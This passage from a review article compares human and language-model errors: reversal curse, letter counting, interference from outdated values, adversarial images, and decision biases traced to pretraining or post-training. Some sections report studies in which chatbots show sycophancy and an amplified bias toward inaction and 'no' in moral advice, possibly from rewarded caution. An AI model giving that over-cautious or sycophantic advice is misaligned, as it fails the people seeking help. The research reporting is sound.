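People sometimes share claims they doubt, for example because the claims are entertaining, but the models treated believing and sharing as nearly the same thing. Their answers also made beliefs look far more predictable than they are. Some of this may come from the analysis, because Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers for each participant, which removes random variation that remains in one person's answers.

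Averaging doesn't easily explain why the models relied on different parts of the profile. To measure how much each part mattered, Choi and colleagues removed it and calculated

loss = 1 − (R² without that part ÷ R² with the full profile),

where R² is the share of variation that the profile explains. If R² falls from 0.20 to 0.15 without the information about someone's social network, the loss is 25%. For the human answers, removing either the social network or the attitudes and habits caused a substantial loss. For the models' answers, removing the network made almost no difference. This was true whether the network came first or last in the profile, so its position in the prompt was not the reason.

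The cause may be in the training data. Choi and colleagues searched an open model's training text and found 187 passages that linked misinformation to features in the profiles. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy came up often. The models' written reasoning also mentioned attitudes and habits more than social networks. If writers emphasise attitudes when they explain misinformation, models may have learned to overestimate how much attitudes matter. But a social network is also harder to use as evidence, because the model has to combine facts about several people. Choi and colleagues did not retrain a model on different text, so they could not separate these explanations.

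### Sources and groups

Borah and colleagues note that people tend to trust information from members of their own group. Han and colleagues varied only whether a statement came from the user or the assistant, a much simpler difference than that between a friend and a political opponent. No study described here gave people and models the same false claim from the same set of sources.

Griffin and colleagues came closest to comparing the effects of group identity. They gave GPT-3 a mock news article from an earlier experiment with 7,286 people in 15 countries. The article warned that people would soon be able to afford less, and some versions blamed politicians, immigrants or both. On a seven-point scale, blaming politicians made the article more persuasive, by 0.08 points for people and 0.48 for GPT-3. Blaming immigrants made it less persuasive, by 0.12 points for people and 0.93 for GPT-3.

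GPT-3 reproduced the direction of both effects, including the immigrant effect that had surprised the original researchers, but greatly exaggerated their size. Among people who felt more deprived, blaming politicians or immigrants had a more positive effect on willingness to act, but GPT-3's answers showed no such difference. The forecast used to measure persuasion was not clearly false, so the experiment doesn't show that group identity makes people and models believe the same misinformation.

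## Which model failures do people not share?

Superstitions and repeated claims can mislead both people and models, but other model failures look unlike human errors. Models have miscounted the letters in short words, failed to infer that B is A after learning that A is B, used old values after newer ones had replaced them, and misread photographs after changes that nobody would notice. However, few researchers who study these failures test people on the same tasks, so it is often only an assumption that people would do better.

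### Counting letters

In 2024, many chatbots answered "two" when asked how many Rs there are in "strawberry". *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into three tokens.

| Token | Rs it contains | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| st | 0 | One number |
| raw | 1 | One number |
| berry | 2 | One number |

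As with DEEPSEEK, the model has to learn the spelling from its training text, where people seldom spell words out. A person reading the word can see its letters.

That doesn't make people infallible. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the tokens as "str", "raw" and "berry", which would spell "strrawberry".

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but made mistakes in 17% of the words, and most of the models made mistakes in more than half. Common words were no easier than rare ones. Errors correlated most strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) and much less with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). The models rarely reported letters that weren't in the word. When a letter appeared two or three times, they usually counted too few.

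When a letter appeared exactly twice, the models did about equally badly whether the two copies were in the same token or different ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting, not tokenization. But the tokenizer hides the spelling in both cases, and a model may have learned that "berry" contains an R without learning that it contains two. The result mainly shows that adding up letters across tokens is not the difficult part. In the byte-model experiments described earlier, access to the letters clearly helped only after extra training on letter tasks, which suggests that the tokenizer and a lack of such training both matter.

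Fu and colleagues also suggest that models may favour the answers 0 and 1 because most letters appear once or not at all in a given word. If so, models learn this error from the data, but the data need not contain any human miscounts.

Models can get around the tokenizer by spelling words out, as DeepSeek-R1 did with DEEPSEEK. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), GPT-4o found all three Rs in "strawberry" when asked to list the letters first. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, found them without that instruction, though it took about 22 seconds. Current reasoning models can also spell words out, so Fu and colleagues' error rates probably don't apply to them. A correct answer about "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because the question is famous and newer models have probably seen it in training.

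### Turning a fact around

People who learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often can't. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

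GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4's training data are secret and it may have been trained not to give out information about private individuals. But the pretrained Llama models, which had no such training, also did much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

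The models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. The problem arises in training. In the sentence "A is B", a model that predicts the next token learns to predict B from A. It never has to predict A from B, because B comes later. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove this for a very simple network that trains only on the sequence AB. As training continues,

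P(B | A) → 1, while P(A | B) = 1/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the reversed fact would keep a probability of 0.002%, the same as a random guess.

Unlike next-token models, masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Training can therefore turn "A is B" into "[blank] is B", so the model has to work out A from B. Jeon and colleagues finetuned two diffusion models and three next-token models on facts in one order and tested them in both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on T-REx, a collection of general facts, and on reversed facts about parents and children.

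| Model | Training | T-REx, same order | T-REx, reversed | Parents, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next token | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Next token | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The diffusion models mostly avoid the reversal curse. Dream started out as a next-token model, which may explain its lower score on T-REx. Qwen3.5 is a recent reasoning model and still fails. All five models are small, but a larger one would have the same difficulty with any fact that its training text gives in only one order. The problem may be harder to see in large models because their training text gives most well-known facts in both orders.

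Diffusion models also have no causal mask, so this comparison can't show whether the objective or the design makes the difference. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) separated the two in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They kept the causal mask in Gemma 3 4B but also trained the model to write out whole sentences after seeing them with a gap. Its accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45%. BERT, which has no causal mask and learns by filling in gaps, reached 86%. But when the researchers never hid the name the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to 0%. Removing the mask is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning reversed facts, which depends mostly on whether training ever requires the model to predict A from B.

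A diffusion model's accuracy on reversed sequences can depend on how it marks each token's position. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion networks on short sequences in one order, changing only how the networks marked position. Accuracy on the reversed order was 11.5% when position was mixed into the token's content, and 43.1% and 99.8% with two methods that let position affect only attention. A one-layer next-token network scored 0%.

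Changing the data also works. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed facts. The forward text contained no mistake, though, so the models had no error to inherit. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, instead blame the way these networks represent concepts. They overcame the curse without reversed text or a change to the mask by using a design that predicts internal representations instead of tokens. Their result doesn't contradict the explanation based on training, because they changed the objective as well as the design.

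People also find one direction easier. Psychologists have often found backward recall harder than forward recall, and Berglund and colleagues point out that reciting the alphabet backwards is slow. But they know of no case in which people fail completely, as GPT-3 did. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) note in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* that almost all earlier experiments had either accidentally taught the backward associations too or shown both items at once. In their own experiments, people who learned arbitrary pairs in one direction still formed the backward association, even with a one-second delay between the items.

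This makes a complete reversal failure look unlike a human error, but the people and models were tested under different conditions. A person can keep the first item in mind during a one-second delay and think about the pair in both directions. That may be closer to a model with the fact in its prompt, which can also reverse it. A closer comparison would test people days after they read many sentences about strangers.

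### Values that should be out of date

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model asked for the latest reading may answer 128. Psychologists call it "proactive interference" when older information gets in the way of newer information.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models with lists of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed in with those of the other categories, and the model had to give the last value of each. Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list, and eventually some had never been in it.

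The number of categories a model had to report also affected accuracy. In one experiment, Wang and Sun changed only that number and kept the list the same length. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two categories but less than 5% with 46. Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, and wrong answers then clustered around the values just before that instruction. Inserting a fake question and answer partway through, as if one task had ended and another had begun, helped considerably more.

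Wang and Sun contrast this decline with human memory, in which accuracy levels off as outdated items accumulate. They take the human result from earlier experiments and report no human tests of their own. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite this work for the claim that such interference affects models much more than people. The longest list contains 18,400 updates, and few people could remember the last value for all 46 categories after hearing it once. If they could look back through a printed list, most would presumably find the right values, though slowly. Either test could be fair, but the results might be very different.

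In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the last value in such lists. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the last. All 39 models were better overall at recalling first values. In people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse, although Chattaraj and Raj, who took this pattern from the literature, note that it depends on the experiment. The advantage for first values varied greatly between models. Out of a maximum of about 188, o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for last ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

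The lost value is often still available inside the model. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied dialogues in which a user changes a preference several times. When Qwen2.5 7B answered with an old preference, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state gave the current preference an average probability of 85%. The model's attention, however, had shifted toward the old ones.

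A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the current value receives three times as much attention as each old one. With k old values, its share of the attention is

3 ÷ (3 + k).

The share is 60% with two old values, 27% with eight and 4% with 64. The current value is always the strongest single candidate, but more than three old values together outweigh it. Guo and colleagues also found evidence that attention helps cause the errors. In a small model, switching off the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the wrong answers, compared with 9% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

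This points to the architecture, but training evidently matters too. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. These newer models presumably still rely on attention, so they must have learned to use it better or to check their answers by reasoning. None of these experiments compared models with the same design trained on different text, so they can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

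The best models therefore no longer reliably fail the simple version of the task. Guo and colleagues' harder version uses logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations that move items between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's other answers ran out of space. Both got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state instead of the log. But this task requires following a long chain of moves as well as ignoring old values. It would probably require pen and paper for a person, and Guo and colleagues did not test any people.

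### Images with invisible changes

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. People may still see a dog in a photograph that the network labels a cat with high confidence. Yang and colleagues count this sensitivity to individual pixels among the illusions that only AI has.

Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, choosing "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction favours "cat", the total rises by

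ε × (sum of the sizes of all the weights).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.0001 in size and each value moves one step, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 15. A photograph with a total of −10 would then change from "dog" to "cat", although no pixel would look different. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can calculate which direction to move each pixel in much the same way.

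*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that patterns people can't see can help a network classify ordinary images, which helps explain why the network gives weight to them. The researchers altered photographs so that a network would misclassify them, for example a dog as a cat, and then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible patterns must carry information that helps identify real cats. The researchers called these patterns "non-robust features" because they are useful but easy to disturb.

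They also made a training set with most of these patterns removed. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was harder to fool, though somewhat less accurate on normal photographs. Since changing the data reduced the error, the data are part of the cause. But the original photographs and their labels were correct, and people had not made the network's mistake, so the network did not inherit it from them.

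Such changes may slightly affect people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and made them choose between two labels. The alterations, designed to fool several networks at once, made people somewhat more likely to choose the wrong label. The same patterns had less effect when turned upside down, so poorer image quality was not the only cause. However, the alterations were larger than those needed to fool a network, and people had little time to check what they had seen.

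In later experiments, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked. The researchers showed them two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. People chose the version altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps out of 255. They would not have called either picture a cat. The same kind of change reverses a network's answer but shifts people's choices only slightly, and detecting that shift took a forced choice and many participants.

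## Which biases come from pretraining and which from later training?

Observing a failure isn't enough to tell when a model acquired it, whether or not people make the same error, so researchers compare models that had the same pretraining but different post-training, or the reverse. For biases in judgement and decisions, these comparisons seem to conflict. Some suggest that pretraining determines which biases a model has, while in others the biases hardly appear before post-training.

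### Swapping the instruction data

The main evidence that biases come from pretraining is a study by Itzhak and colleagues of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. Each model's makers had used a set of example instructions to turn it into an assistant. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and an assistant, while T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers finetuned each model on its own set and on the other model's set, a method they call "cross-tuning".

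They repeated each combination with three random seeds, numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This gave 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 finetuned models. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

Each model was then tested for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Its 32 scores place it at a point in a 32-dimensional space, so models with similar biases lie close together. The six Tulu-2 models should lie apart from the six Flan models if biases come from the instruction data, and the OLMo models should lie apart from the T5 models if biases come from pretraining.

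One measure of this separation is the silhouette score. For a single model it is

(b − a) ÷ max(a, b),

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and 0 when they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
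|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by pretrained model was significantly better than chance. An algorithm that searched for two groups without information about the models' training also reached 0.104. But this score is small. Models with different pretrained bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%.

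When the researchers used 6,000 scores from individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the silhouette was 0.066 for pretrained models and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were significant, so the instruction data also had a detectable effect.

### How much depends on chance

Much of the overlap comes from the random seeds. OLMo's three runs on Tulu-2 differed only in seed, yet scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. T5's runs on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within one percentage point across each set of runs. A study that trained each model once could therefore have reported either a strong bias or none.

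Averaging over the seeds makes the results clearer, so the table shows average scores for four of the 32 biases. Belief bias here means accepting valid arguments more readily when their conclusions are believable.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
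| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Belief bias and framing vary with the pretrained model, as Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion would predict. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data instead, and all six Tulu-2 runs scored higher than all six Flan runs. If the data made no difference, such a complete separation would occur for a given bias about 0.2% of the time. Across 32 biases, however, the chance of at least one is about 7%. Status quo bias shows no clear pattern.

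The scores of the original assistants, whose makers had trained all their parameters, don't always match these averages. The original OLMo assistant scored −0.02 for loss aversion, although it was also trained on Tulu-2. The original T5 assistant scored 0.44 for framing, higher than the original OLMo's 0.35. Belief bias followed the same pattern as in the averages, at −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Across all the biases, the averages correlated with the original assistants' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The overall grouping is therefore more reliable than the result for any one bias.

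### What "pretraining" includes

The result doesn't show that the biases came from human text, because "pretraining" in this experiment includes the models' designs as well as the text they were trained on. T5 reads its prompt without a causal mask and learned by filling in gaps, while OLMo uses a causal mask and learned by predicting the next token. The models also differ in size and tokenizer.

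Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six assistants that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or a collection of ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the assistants were grouped by pretrained model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. These assistants had full finetuning, so the pattern doesn't depend on LoRA. Llama 2 and Mistral are also much closer in design than OLMo and T5, since both have a causal mask and predict the next token. This makes architecture a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. With six models, there are only ten ways to form two groups of three, so the best grouping would match the pretrained models by chance one time in ten.

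The two-by-two experiment from the first section's worked example could separate the effects of text and architecture here. Researchers would pretrain two architectures on each of two collections of text, one with the human error and one without it, and give all four models the same instructions. They would also need several seeds for both pretraining and finetuning. Researchers have varied the architecture for some order and position biases, but not for all 32 biases.

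### One design, 25 collections of text

Half of that experiment has been done for social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with the same design and settings, each trained on a different mix of text. The tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

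Changing the training text made little difference to the overall scores. On StereoSet, one of the two tests, models trained on either of two large collections, or on mixtures of them, scored between 61.0% and 63.5%, with no steady rise or fall as the proportions changed. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions.

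Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers tested only one random seed for each mix. In ten runs of a smaller model that differed only in their seeds, StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points, so two runs would typically differ by about one point. Scores for individual types of stereotype varied far more. On the other test, CrowS-Pairs, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points between seeds, compared with four for the whole test.

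The small effect of the mix doesn't mean that text is unimportant. All 25 mixes presumably contained the same common stereotypes, so none of the models shows what would happen without them. Yahia and colleagues therefore also looked for the stereotypes in the training text of two other models. They measured how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [P(both words) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))].

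If one word appears in 2% of passages and another in 1%, they should appear together in 0.02% of passages by chance. If they appear together in 0.04%, the PMI is log 2, or about 0.7. The researchers compared the PMI of the stereotypical wording with that of the alternative, and checked whether the difference predicted the model's preference.

At the start of training, when the models knew nothing, their preferences did not follow the stereotypes in their training text. From step 2,000 onward, the models tended to prefer the stereotypes that were stronger in that text. Most of the bias in the smallest OLMo 2 model appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while its general language ability was also improving quickly. The match between the models' preferences and their training text is better evidence of inheritance than cross-tuning provides, because the researchers found the stereotypes in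 the text. It is still a correlation, since they didn't remove the associations and retrain the models.

Post-training changed these stereotypes only slightly. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. Yahia and colleagues also disrupted the word for the social group in each sentence, which weakened the stereotype. They then restored the model's internal state at particular points. Copying states from the pretrained model into its post-trained version brought the stereotype back about as well as restoring the post-trained model's own states. The two versions therefore seem to represent stereotypes in much the same way.

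Decision biases may behave differently from stereotypes. A model can learn a stereotype from which words occur together, but loss aversion involves comparing amounts and choosing between them, which word pairs alone don't capture.

### Biases that grow after pretraining

The best-known evidence that biases can come from post-training is an earlier study by some of the same researchers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared three pretrained models with assistants based on them. One test was for the certainty effect. A model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option has the higher expected value in both cases, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 when it is certain.

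They also tested belief bias, scoring valid and invalid arguments separately. For valid arguments, the score is how much more often a model answers correctly when the conclusion is believable than when the argument is about invented things. For invalid arguments, it is how much more often the model answers correctly when the conclusion is unbelievable.

| Model | Tuning | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
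|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The assistants scored higher in every case, and most of the differences were significant. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

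A pretrained model can score near zero without choosing rationally. In the decoy test, the pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. The researchers also used different measurements for the two kinds of model. They read the assistants' answers from the generated text, but for the pretrained models, which often did not answer the question, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers.

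When the researchers showed the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated choices before testing it, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about as high as the assistant scored without examples. The pretrained Mistral seems to have already had the bias but not shown it until the format was clear. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and they may differ in more than tuning.

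### Can both findings be right?

The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues are compatible because they varied different things. Cross-tuning changed which instructions a model was finetuned on, but every model was finetuned. Suppose two pretrained models score 0.02 and 0.05 on a bias, and finetuning on either instruction set raises the scores to 0.20 and 0.50. The finetuned models would group perfectly by pretrained base, even though nearly all of the measured bias appeared during finetuning.

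Post-training could enlarge a bias from pretraining by making answers more uniform. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models on predicting people's judgements. Post-training greatly reduced the variation in their answers and increased their average error in one direction, for example from 0.017 to 0.092 in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model. Suppose a pretrained model answers "no" with a probability of 55%, and post-training raises the odds to the fifth power. The new odds are (0.55 ÷ 0.45)⁵ ≈ 2.7, so the model would answer "no" 73% of the time, and a small bias from pretraining would look like one that post-training had introduced.

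Finetuning did not just enlarge the pretrained models' existing bias scores. On belief bias with valid arguments, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After finetuning on either instruction set, OLMo's average was clearly negative and T5's was positive, so the direction still depended on the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" that later training brings out. Their results fit this idea, but they inferred the latent bias from finetuned models and did not observe it directly.

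Other comparisons also suggest that the source depends on the bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that misleading cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, swayed assistants but almost never swayed the pretrained models they were made from. However, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the components that carry a user's stated opinion in Llama 3.1 8B are already present in the pretrained model. Post-training strengthened them and left the components that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. A similar change may explain the increased trust in users' claims that Han and colleagues found after instruction tuning.

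Pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5 were almost equally optimistic about research proposals. According to *SoundnessBench* (2026), the pretrained version recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and the post-trained version 19.2%, while both recognised more than 92% of the sound ones.

Qwen may be a special case. Its pretrained version was also the exception in the experiment with misleading cues. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), models predicted the result of a coin toss that the user had described as fair. Post-trained models gave a higher probability to the side that led to a harmless task, while pretrained models hardly did. Qwen 2.5 72B was the only exception among the pretrained models, and a mild one. If Qwen's developers include many instructions and answers in its pretraining text, its pretrained versions would already be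 partly assistants, which would make them a poor baseline. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

Post-training can also produce a bias that people barely have. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas in three studies, with 285, 474 and 491 human participants. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the assistant version of Llama 3.1.

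The researchers looked for two biases. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would lead to a better result. Yes–no bias is a preference for answering "yes" or for answering "no", regardless of which action the answer implies. For example, someone on an important call hears that their roommate has a serious problem. A model with omission bias advises staying on the call whether the question is "Do you leave?" or "Do you stay?" A model biased toward "no" answers "no" to both questions, so it advises staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

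People showed omission bias, but the models showed more of it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

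The bias toward "no" was different, because people hardly had it. In the study based on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, changing the wording shifted people's decisions by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models tend to answer "no" regardless of meaning, whereas people in surveys tend to agree with statements.

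Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the assistant showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Centaur is a useful control because a pretrained model might seem unbiased only because its answers are erratic. Its results suggest that the biases come from the content or rewards of chatbot training, not from finetuning itself. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the assistant and Centaur differ in both their data and their training methods.

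Omission bias could be inherited from raters who prefer inaction themselves. That explanation fits the yes–no bias less well, because people barely share it. Raters may instead have rewarded cautious answers, and "no" is usually the cautious answer when someone asks whether to do something risky. The model would then have learned to prefer "no" even where it isn't cautious. A reward for caution could also explain GPT-4's reluctance to say what the speaker in a faux pas story knew. No experiment that changed the ratings directly supports either explanation.

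Newer models no longer share a simple preference for "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on similar dilemmas, changing both the wording of the question and the order of the options. On Huang's scale, −1 is the strongest possible pull toward "no" and +1 the strongest toward "yes". If d₁ is the pull when "yes" comes first in the list of options and d₂ is the pull when "no" comes first, then

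word effect = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2 and position effect = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. This implies that d₂ was −0.49. The model therefore favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased, with a d₁ of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards whichever label meant "yes". It would tend to approve of an action when asked whether it approved, and to oppose the same action when asked whether it opposed it. A test that only swapped the questions and the order of "yes" and "no" would have missed this.

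Huang tested no pretrained models, so these results don't show where the newer biases come from. Outsiders can't repeat the Llama comparison on Claude, GPT or Gemini, because their developers don't release the pretrained versions.

### How models copy people's choices

Even when a bias comes from human text, the model may not learn it by averaging the choices of the many biased people it reads about. Yechiam and Tarabeih studied how models copy people by putting descriptions of human behaviour in the prompt. As described earlier, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 favoured a currency even when people's choices showed no preference for it. In its written replies, GPT-4o always inferred that people did prefer it.

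In the version where people actually preferred one currency, 37.5% of the runs followed that preference when doing so cost nothing, but only 17% did when it halved the expected winnings.

The models paid no attention to how many people had made a choice. In another experiment, they read that participants had either avoided or accepted bets with possible losses, and that the study had 43 or 10,583 participants. The models then decided which coin tosses to accept, each with a gain of $6 and a different loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion as

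λ = ½ × (6 ÷ smallest rejected loss + 6 ÷ largest accepted loss).

A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 has a λ of ½ × (1.2 + 1.5) = 1.35. A λ of about 1 means the model weighs losses and gains equally. The table also gives the values from the experiment with scientific abstracts, described earlier.

| What the prompt reported | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people avoided losses | 1.26 | 1.74 |
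| 43 people avoided losses | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people sought gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people sought gains | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| A paper's estimate of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| A paper's estimate of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Both models became more loss-averse after reading about loss-averse people, but the paper with the high estimate of loss aversion had a large effect on GPT-4o and a small one on Qwen. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, its loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.52 after the high-estimate paper and 1.08 after the low-estimate one.

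The models copied all of this from the prompt, and training text may affect them differently. GPT-4o's answers without a paper in the prompt are evidence against a simple version of inheritance. It had presumably learned from many descriptions of loss aversion, one of the most famous findings in behavioural economics, but its λ was only 1.09. Either those descriptions had little effect on its choices, or post-training weakened the effect. Researchers could find out by training copies of one model with and without papers on loss aversion, then measuring each copy's loss aversion before and after post-training.

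## Which biases does the architecture produce?

People recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models, which answered questions about a set of documents best when the relevant document was near the beginning or the end. The researchers described information in between as "lost in the middle". Researchers can rule out human text as the source of such order effects by training networks on data that contain no human judgements. It is hard to show that a model didn't learn loss aversion from human text, because the text contains so much of it.

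### Does the pattern come from human writing?

In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave the pretrained model GPT-J lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, then "Paul has a" to complete. The model recalled the first and last facts best, as people do. Janik argues that models inherit this pattern, and suggests that people arrange their writing to suit their own memory and that models learn this arrangement from text.

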